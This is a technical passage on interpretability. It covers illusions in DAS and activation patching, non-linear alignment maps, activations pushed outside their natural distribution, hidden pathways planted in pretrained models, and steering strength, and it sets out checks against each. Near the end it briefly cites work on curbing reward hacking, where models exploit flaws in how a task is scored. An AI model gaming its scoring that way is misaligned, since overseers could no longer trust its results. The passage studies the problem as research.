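The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP even makes the correct answer slightly more likely. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching the MLP direction activates a normally inactive pathway, and called this an interpretability illusion. They also showed that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes, so such an edit can also work through a normally inactive pathway. This could help explain why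 Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit facts at layers where tracing does not detect them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". Inputs naturally cause variation in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation will usually overlap with those directions. They argued that the test would also reject unit 3 in the copying network, because part of that unit's direction lies in a direction where the output weights cancel out. When they removed this part, the swap from 1 to 5 raised the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change.

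Removing part of the direction shortens it, and that figure depends on leaving it short, as Wu and colleagues did. They expected that rescaling it to length 1 would increase the loss, but rescaling eliminates the loss. The hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. However, the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) also keeps its full effect, because removing the disconnected part turns both directions into the same one, (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish a faithful direction from a misleading one in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

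Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because a direction that flips 4.2% of answers is hardly a successful alignment when the model gets 91.6% right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to this task, so one that removes about half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely flips the answer by itself. Their argument seems right, and the contrast with patching the whole MLP doesn't depend on the 4.2%. Wu and colleagues are also right that overlap with ignored dimensions doesn't by itself make a direction misleading. The two sides' positions were close in the end. The conference version (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) lists Geiger, who helped create DAS and signed the reply, as a co-author.

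After training a direction, it makes sense to patch the whole component as well. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has almost none, the direction needs further evidence. Another way to reduce the risk, according to Makelov and colleagues, is to train in the residual stream. The swap can also produce activations outside the model's normal range, which the next section covers.

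### Maps that can align almost anything

DAS uses rotations, so it assumes that variables lie along straight directions. Causal abstraction itself doesn't require this. A researcher could replace the rotation with any reversible map, including a neural network that bends the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

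- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means, roughly, that an activation identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore work like a lookup table. It can identify the base and source inputs, look up the algorithm's answer for that pair, and return an activation that makes the network output that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. We would then learn nothing about how the network works from a perfect IIA.

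The assumptions are fairly mild for language models, though not always true. Sutter and colleagues note that a model's final layer may be unable to produce some outputs. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it.

In their experiments on the task with two equalities, the IIA of rotations dropped in the third layer of a small network, which seemed to show where the variables were easy to access. This pattern disappeared with a non-linear map, which had nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

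The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. Only the two larger models learn this task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. During the largest model's training, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy, while the IIA of the most complex map was close to 100% from the start.

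Testing with new names partly addresses this problem. The non-linear map failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training, apparently because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. Tests on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this. IIA measured only on inputs similar to the training data is therefore weak evidence for any flexible map. The transfer tests on Alpaca follow the same logic.

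Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, connect the objection to an older debate. Philosophers had defined a physical system as implementing a computation if some mapping connects the states of the two. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, so the definition needs stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Many researchers use only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* does, citing this objection. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the variable is encoded linearly. Otherwise, they advise examining how IIA changes with the complexity of the map, although they know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

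### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features*, a November 2026 follow-up by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, shows that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. They trained a linear map on Pythia-1B for a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Swapping the resulting coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" changed the verb as the rule predicts. The map had connected two directions that the model uses separately, one to distinguish gender and the other to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

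This resembles the example of Makelov and colleagues, but neither direction has to be inactive or disconnected in normal use. A general linear map can stretch the axes, which can turn a small difference in gender into a large effect on the verb. Suppose a is the value along the gender direction, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and b is the value along a perpendicular direction that controls the verb. Both sentences have the same b. Swapping along one rotated axis can change b by at most 1, half the difference in a. A general linear map can instead use the coordinates a and b − 5a. Changing a from −1 to 1 while keeping b − 5a fixed then raises b by 10. Rotations are safer, but Sutter and colleagues proved that they can also create such features under stricter conditions.

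The same thing can happen with a variable that sounds plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The benchmark MIB includes this carry as a candidate variable. Copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to locate a carry in it. Sutter and colleagues aligned the variable by using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

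They then removed the two-dimensional subspace from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The model adds almost as well without the subspace, even though swapping values in it can control the answer. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could account for part of this result. But they could also use the direction that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one to shift answers by amounts other than 10, and such shifts are unrelated to carrying.

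Researchers can use implausible variables as a control, much as they use control tasks with random labels to test a probe. If the same kind of map can also make the verb depend on gender, or make a carry add 7 instead of 10, then high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the intended variable is weak evidence that the model uses it.

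## How overwritten activations leave the natural distribution, and when that misleads

A model's later layers were trained on activations produced by its earlier layers, but a setter can replace those activations with other values. The natural distribution of a site is the distribution of its activations when the unmodified model runs on its ordinary inputs. Divergence is an overwritten activation's departure from that distribution. It is common and often harmless, but it can also make the model produce the expected answer through a computation it never otherwise uses.

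### How two natural activations make an unnatural one

Patching can move an activation outside the natural distribution even when each neuron has a value it takes naturally, because those values may never occur together. Suppose a site has two neurons, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Relative to the disc's centre, the source activation is (r, 0) and the base activation is (0, r), both on the edge. Patching the first neuron from source to base gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% farther out than the edge.

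Grant and colleagues use this example in their 2025 paper on divergent representations and prove a general version. Patching between natural activations is certain to stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of values its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition, and the activations of correlated neurons don't form such a box.

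The theorem shows that some patches leave the set, but not how many. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random pairs give a point outside it. If they all lie on the circle at its edge, almost every pair gives a point off the circle.

Copying the whole vector from the source run keeps the overwritten activation within the natural distribution, because the model produced that vector. But the activations at other token positions still come from the base run, so later layers may receive a combination that no prompt produces.

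### Measured divergence in language models

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three common methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They used 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
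- **Boundless DAS** swaps values along trained directions. They repeated the price test from the previous section and compared 1,000 activations.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match another set. For example, the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} are 1 apart. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so the researchers used that distance as a baseline. All three methods exceeded it, even the autoencoder, which was meant only to replace an activation with a close copy, not to change the model's behaviour.

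These measurements show that divergence occurs even with methods that reliably produce the intended behaviour. The researchers point out that the measurements don't show that conclusions based on those methods are wrong.

Some interventions keep activations much closer to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines steering, patching and added noise in Gemma 3. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, while the length ratio between natural activations at the same position was mostly between 0.90 and 1.11. The altered activations also had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The paper also describes this similarity as well within the natural range, but that range was mostly between 0.997 and 1, so a similarity of 0.99 would fall outside it.

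A control in the same study is more convincing. It applied the same interventions one token later, which moved the activations about as far but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would probably have affected confidence similarly at both positions.

### A flip through a silent unit

A small network from Grant and colleagues shows how divergence can mislead. The activation at the site is (a, b, c, d), and the next layer has three units. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

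- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three units. The network chooses class A if the score is above 0 and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations.

To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class averages. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

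| | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

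The write flips both B activations to class A, so its success rate is 100%. In case 2, the flip comes from unit 1, which also identifies one of the natural A activations. In case 1, the flip comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. Without unit 3, the case 1 score would stay at 0 and the success rate would be 50%.

Grant and colleagues call unit 3 a hidden pathway, meaning any unit, direction or part of a network that is inactive on natural activations but influences the output under an intervention. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count case 1 as evidence of how the network tells the classes apart, although no ordinary run uses unit 3.

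As confirmation, the paper notes that the flip in case 1 disappears if we move the written activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. However, this check doesn't isolate the hidden pathway, because it also removes the flip in case 2, even though case 2 used a natural unit. In both cases, the nearest mixture is the class A average, which scores 0.

A misleading route can also run through units that are normally active. In another of the paper's examples, the score is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, and its sign determines the decision. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the first two terms cancel and h₃ and h₄ alone determine the score. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) scores −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which scores 1 − 3 + 1 = −1.

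This matches the source's output exactly, although the patch didn't overwrite the two neurons that normally determine the score. Every neuron's value is within its natural range. The paper calls such exact cancellation unlikely in real models, but the example shows why checking each neuron separately isn't enough.

### A change that appears only in another context

A write can also look successful in one context and cause an unrelated error in another. Grant and colleagues extend the three-unit network with a third class, C, and a number v that represents the context:

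- output A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- output B = 0.25
- output C = unit 3 + v − 1

The network chooses the class with the highest output, and a tie goes to the earlier letter.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C | The network chooses C when v is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | v − 1 | 1.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | v − 1 | 1.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0.25 | v − 1 | 1.25 |
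| Class B, case 1, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0.25 | v − 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Class B, case 2, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0.25 | v − 1 | 1.25 |

At v = 0, overwriting turns both B activations into A, as intended. When v is between 0.75 and 1.25, the overwritten activation in case 1 gives C, whereas every natural activation gives A or B. (The paper says only that v would not naturally lead to C below 1, but its equations give these higher thresholds.) The hidden pathway raises output C by 0.5 at v = 0, but this has no visible effect until the context raises C further.

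The paper calls this a dormant behavioural change. Nobody can test every context, so a successful result is most likely to hold in contexts like those tested. For example, a steering vector that works on short questions could have a different effect in a long conversation.

### Divergence that later layers ignore

Some departures from the natural distribution have no effect on the output. In the three-unit network, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any activation leaves the input to every unit the same. The input to unit 1 changes by 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. The input to unit 2 doesn't change, because b stays the same. The input to unit 3 changes by 2 − 5 + 3 = 0.

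Adding ten times this vector to the first B activation gives (20, 0, 51, −30), which is far from any natural activation, yet all three units behave exactly as before. The write that activated unit 3 changed no coordinate by more than 0.5, so distance from the natural distribution is a poor guide to harm.

The null space of a matrix is the set of directions it ignores. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything the model computes after the site, and argue that divergence in ignored directions is harmless to many claims. It can still undermine others. In (20, 0, 51, −30), the first coordinate contributes 15 to the input of unit 1 and the fourth contributes −15. A claim about how much each coordinate contributes to that unit would be very wrong if it were based on this activation. Similarly, a change might alter layer 10 but cancel out before the output, which matters for a claim about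 layer 10 but not for one about the final answer.

Later layers may also use only part of the information in a value. Suppose the output depends on whether each number is positive but not on its size, and two variables that rise and fall together have the natural values (1, 1) and (4, 4). Swapping the second variable's value can give (4, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign is the same. This doesn't undermine the claim that the second variable affects the output through its sign.

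### Which claims need natural activations

| Claim | Example | Does it matter whether the activation is natural? |
|---|---|---|
| This write changes the behaviour | Adding this vector makes the model answer in Spanish | No, for the prompts tested |
| This site can control the behaviour | Writes at layer 8 can determine the language | No, although the result may not hold in other contexts |
| This is how the model normally does it | The model answers in Spanish because of this value at layer 8 | Yes, unless there is a good reason to think the difference doesn't matter |

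In the three-unit network, adding the difference vector changes the answer, and a researcher can control the answer through that site. Both conclusions hold despite unit 3. But because of unit 3, case 1 doesn't support a claim about how the network normally tells the classes apart.

The same issue arose earlier in research on explanations that remove parts of the input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examined methods that score a word's importance by removing it and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we then replace a word with a MASK token. The model never saw this token while learning the task, so its prediction for MASK depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Two models with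 the same training data could therefore give the same word different scores.

Hooker and colleagues objected that such tests can't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of an unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal reply that, for one trained model, replacing the word certainly caused the prediction to change. Their own objection is that people read the score as a description of what the model learned from its data. Activation patching carries a similar risk, since its effects are real but people can easily mistake them for how the model normally works.

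A claim about a model's normal operation is stronger if later layers use the inserted value as they would a natural one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on a puzzle in which each move changes a state. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after every move. They then edited the activation at one written state to encode a different state, leaving the text unchanged.

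The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit could not have been merely promoting one answer.

### Steering far beyond the natural range

Shih and colleagues got very different results for steering vectors on ordinary language tasks. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They had a Llama model translate words into Spanish and a Qwen model convert verbs to the past tense. For the translation task, the source prompt contained ten correct word pairs, and the base prompt contained the same words with the translations shuffled.

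The table shows how much each write increased the model's preference for the correct answer. The reference write copied the source activations at the last token into the chosen layer and all later layers.

| Write at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Source activations, chosen layer and all later layers | 100% | 100% |
| Source activation, chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
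| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the median difference between the source and base activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The site can clearly control the answer, but neither the activation from the correct prompt nor a vector of natural size had much effect there. The result therefore doesn't show that the model normally performs the task through this activation.

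In Qwen, the direction wasn't very specific either. Three other directions of the same length, including the vector for a different task, had effects of 61 to 67%, while a random direction reached 18%. In Llama, no comparison direction exceeded 9%. These figures come from one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

However, *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer. Large changes also complicate ordinary patching, because the interaction effects described earlier tend to grow with the distance between clean and patched activations, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows.

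Strong steering often makes a model's text less coherent. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the steering strength on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The models' preference for the target concept first rose roughly in line with the strength, then levelled off. Their ability to produce a coherent answer to the task was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues explain this by assuming that strong steering takes activations out of the region that later layers can handle. Their equations fit the curves well, but that doesn't show the explanation is correct.

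Competition between tokens can make a token's probability rise and then fall as steering strength increases, without any hidden pathway. Suppose three possible next tokens have logits of 0, s and 2s − 4, where s is the steering strength. The second token's probability is 50% at s = 0, rises to 79% at s = 2, and falls to 27% at s = 5 because the third token's logit is then higher.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that most tokens follow such a curve in a simplified model whose logits are a linear function of the steered activation. It also tests its predictions on eleven language models. So when an effect fades at high strength, that alone doesn't show that divergence is the cause.

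The path an intervention takes through activation space matters as well as its strength. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would lie only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, far from any day.

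When the researchers steered along such straight lines, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Steering along the loop moved it through the days in order. Across four tasks, outputs on straight paths were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those on curved paths. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with straight-line steering of a model's next-token predictions. So a steering path can pass through atypical activations even when it starts and ends at typical ones.

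### Hidden pathways in pretrained models

The three-unit network shows that hidden pathways are possible, but not that language models contain them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was to match a verb to its subject. The planted units were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' behaviour. Liu and Chen could then switch the units off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

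Distance from the natural activations did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen compared misleading successes, which depended on a planted pathway, with genuine ones. The misleading successes tended to be closer to the natural activations. By two common distance measures, the probability that a misleading success was farther away than a genuine one was between 0.21 and 0.46, where chance is 0.5. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway allows a small, typical-looking change to alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

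Trained interventions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2 to 7% in GPT-2 small and from 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen designed the pathways to have strong effects, so these results show that training can exploit such a pathway if one exists, but not how often one exists.

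To look for natural examples in the unmodified models, the researchers then repeated each intervention while keeping later neurons within the range they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the decision depended on neurons being outside that range, this should shrink the logit difference. For full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in any model and task lost more than a typical natural logit difference.

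Liu and Chen found more suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from using the most important directions at the site. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement then depended on neurons outside their normal range (49 of 154 in one setting). They call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes under a similar restriction showed this pattern.

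These results are reassuring about standard methods only for one kind of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94% of misleading successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, as in the example with the two cancelling neurons.

### When an unnatural activation is the right test

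A rule against unnatural activations would exclude some of the most informative experiments, including the comparison of the copying adder and the two-step adder at the start. On every possible input, unit 2 equals the sum of units 1 and 3. Setting unit 1 to 9 in the run on (1, 2, 3) gives hidden values of 9, 6 and 3, which no input can produce, but only such a combination can distinguish the two networks.

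The test is reliable here because the output is a fixed weighted sum of the three units, so there is no silent unit for the write to activate. A language model may have such units, so the researcher needs other evidence that the write used the normal computation.

The same problem arises whenever two variables always change together in ordinary data. To find out which of them the model uses, a researcher has to change one without the other. Researchers may also deliberately choose an unnatural value. Grant and colleagues note that researchers can test whether later layers ignore a direction by intervening on it and seeing whether anything changes.

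Natural activations are also hard to define exactly. One strict definition would include only those that some prompt can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly mild assumptions, steered activations almost surely fall outside this definition. The possible prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one of them.

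So steering a model into a state doesn't show that a prompt could put it there. But the theorem covers even tiny changes, which may make no practical difference. In experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the steered activations were clearly separate from those of any token the researchers tried. The nearest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt. The researchers leave open how close a steered activation can come to a natural one.

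Researchers estimate the natural distribution from a sample of prompts, and a limited sample can make a normal activation look unnatural. Liu and Chen, for example, took their normal ranges from the same sentence templates they used for the interventions. A neuron that is inactive on sentences about kings in Paris may be active in a recipe or a computer program. But an activation that is normal in a recipe may still be unusual in a sentence about a king.

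## Measuring and reducing the departure from natural activations

No single measurement can show whether a departure from the natural distribution is harmless or produces the right answer through the wrong computation. Researchers therefore combine several checks, and it makes sense to start with the ones that are easiest to run. We can try them on the three-unit network from the previous section, where we already know the correct results. Adding the difference between the class averages to the two class B activations made the network classify both as A. In case 1 the change acted through unit 3, which is normally silent, and in case 2 it acted through unit 1, which the network normally uses.

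### Distance from natural activations

Comparing the length of the overwritten activation with the lengths of natural ones takes one line of code and catches steering vectors that are dozens of times too long. It detects nothing in the three-unit network, because both overwritten activations have a length of 1.32, within the natural range of 1 to 1.41.

The distance to the nearest natural activation also takes direction into account. It is 0.87 for both writes, while each natural activation is 1 away from its nearest neighbour. Both writes therefore look typical by this measure, which does not distinguish the misleading one from the genuine one.

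A third option is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average, relative to how much natural activations vary in each direction. The *reward-lens* library flags a patched activation if this distance is above 2. That threshold would be sensible for a single number, but it is too low for a residual stream. The typical distance of a normally distributed vector from its average is about the square root of its number of dimensions, which is 64 for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a threshold of 2 would also flag practically every natural activation. It is better to set the threshold using natural activations that were not used to estimate the average and the variation.

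The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two answers. But a patch that works through the model's normal mechanism should also have a large effect, so this rule can label good experiments pernicious.

Liu and Chen tested distances from natural activations on a small network with planted hidden pathways. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the misleading interventions, three distance measures also flagged 93 to 100% of the harmless departures. Distances are worth reporting because they describe how far an overwritten activation is from natural ones, but they are a poor test of whether an intervention is misleading.

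### Distance between whole distributions

Computing the earth mover's distance described earlier requires natural activations with the value the write was meant to insert. If a write changes Spain to Italy, comparing the result with natural activations for Spain would count the intended change as divergence.

A measured distance from natural activations means little without a baseline, which is the distance between two sets of natural activations. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and the spread of two sets. Its baseline was 0.22 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 2.60 in one with 8 billion. A distance of 2 would therefore be about nine times the baseline in the smaller model and below the baseline in the larger one.

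The earth mover's distance is an average, so it can be small even when a few activations are far from natural ones. If 99 activations match natural ones exactly and one is 10 away, the distance is 0.1. It also doesn't depend on which activation belongs to which prompt. Swapping whole vectors among a group of prompts leaves the set unchanged, so the distance is 0, even though every vector may now conflict with the rest of its prompt.

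### Units that become active only under intervention

Whether a departure matters depends on what later layers do with it. In their paper on divergent representations, Grant and colleagues propose a test for this. It isolates the part of the overwritten activation that lies outside the space spanned by its natural neighbours, adds that part to other natural activations, and checks whether the network's output changes. On Liu and Chen's small network, the test wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless departures. But it was unreliable in language models, and in the three-unit network it flags both cases, including the one that uses a natural unit.

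A more direct test is Liu and Chen's check from the previous section, which repeats the intervention with later neurons held within their natural range. It gives a score:

reliance on unusual activity = (logit difference − logit difference with neurons held in range) / typical natural logit difference

Here, a higher logit difference favours the answer the intervention produced. In the three-unit network, holding unit 3 at its natural value of 0 lowers the logit difference in case 1 from 0.5 to 0 and undoes the flip. Case 2 stays at 0.25, so this is the first check that distinguishes the two cases.

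The test succeeds with planted silent units partly by construction, since holding such a unit in range switches it off. Cases in which only the combination of neurons is unusual are harder. For these, Liu and Chen measured how often the test ranks a misleading success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards their natural neighbours before applying the limits raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but it stayed at chance on pronouns in Qwen.

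### How the effect changes with strength

A strength curve shows the effect of a write at many sizes instead of one. The table gives the score in the three-unit network when we scale the difference vector down or up before adding it.

| Share of the difference added | Case 1 (hidden pathway) | Case 2 (natural unit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
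| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 |

The case 2 score rises from the start. The case 1 score stays at 0 until the share reaches two thirds. Unit 3 then switches on, which makes the case 1 score climb six times as steeply as the case 2 score did at first. At a share of 1.5, the hidden pathway contributes to case 2 as well.

A sudden rise is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong. The score also stays at 0 until halfway along the straight line from one natural activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), to another, (0, 1, 1, 0), and only unit 2, a natural unit, responds.

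Researchers can compare intervention strengths across experiments only if they express them relative to some reference. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. Shih and colleagues instead divide by the typical difference between the source and base activations. Their measure is more informative for claims about normal operation, because a vector can be short relative to the stream and still be many times longer than any change the model makes by itself.

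### Repeating the test in other contexts

A write may work well on the prompts used to develop it and badly on others. Raj tested this for steering vectors on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, such as flattering the user. He chose the layer and strength using one set of questions, allowing only a limited loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks, then tested the same settings on new questions.

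The changes in behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets, but the limits on lost accuracy carried over less well. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the nonzero settings passed both the behaviour and accuracy tests on new questions, compared with 72.7% for a limit of 3 points. Some of these failures may be due to noise. If steering changes 3% of the answers on a 1,172-question benchmark, with equal gains and losses, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy still extends to about 1 point below zero.

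Some frozen settings also damaged abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover, and the effects carried over unevenly to free-form answers. When testing a causal claim, it similarly helps to vary the prompt's wording, length and subject, and to look for unexpected answers as well as the intended one.

### Random and matched perturbations as controls

Any sufficiently large change to an activation can alter the output, so researchers usually compare the intervention with a random vector of the same length. Ferrara argues that this control is too weak. Suppose later layers respond strongly to only 100 of an activation's 4,096 dimensions. A random vector typically has about 16% of its length within those dimensions, so it disturbs the model less than a learned vector does, and the comparison exaggerates how special the learned vector is.

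Ferrara's alternative is an impact-matched control, a random direction whose strength the researcher adjusts until it changes the model's predictions as much as the real intervention does. This match is hard to achieve. Ferrara achieved it in one model, overshot it in another, and used random directions of fixed length in the other six. A stronger random vector also moves the activation farther from the natural distribution, so it makes sense to report both length-matched and impact-matched controls.

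Raj compared his steering vectors with three controls:

- random directions of the same length
- vectors built in the same way from examples with shuffled labels
- directions matched on how much they change predictions outside the target behaviour

The real vectors clearly beat all three.

Random directions can also bias the result. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from a category of story events labelled SOCIAL. At one of the higher strengths, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this control, steering towards SOCIAL raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4, so the choice of baseline changes which way of steering appears to work better. The paper describes its single random direction as a limited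 control. Testing many random directions would show how much their effects vary.

Patching experiments need different controls. As controls, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* patches the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and also patches an equal number of heads outside the proposed circuit. The main patch must have a larger effect than either control.

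Outperforming a control shows that an intervention is specific, but not that the model normally works this way. Shih and colleagues' Llama experiment demonstrated this.

### Closer sources and smaller steps

The simplest way to reduce divergence is to choose a source prompt that differs from the base prompt only in the variable of interest. In the earlier disc example, patching one neuron between two points a quarter of the circle apart gave a point 41% outside the edge. If the points are at 40 and 50 degrees instead, the patched point is at most 8% outside.

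For steering, the equivalent is to use the smallest strength that has the intended effect, or to intervene only when necessary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses activation capping, which limits an activation's value along one direction, to stop models from exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. With a cap of 2, a value of 3 falls to 2, while a value of 1.5 stays the same. Subtracting a fixed vector would change both. Capping plausibly keeps activations closer to natural ones, but the paper measured how far the intervention moved them on only five runs per setting.

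### Projecting towards natural activations

Another remedy is to overwrite the activation and then move the result to a nearby natural activation. Deciding what counts as natural is difficult. Grant and colleagues use the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural activations. As the previous section explained, this moves both overwritten activations to the class A average, which scores 0.

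The network doesn't classify that average as A, so any write that lands there will fail. Every other point in the hull has a positive score; (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), for example, scores 0.05. If we instead moved each overwritten activation to the nearest actual class A activation, both flips would succeed trivially. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of projection and is weaker evidence about unit 3 than the paper suggests.

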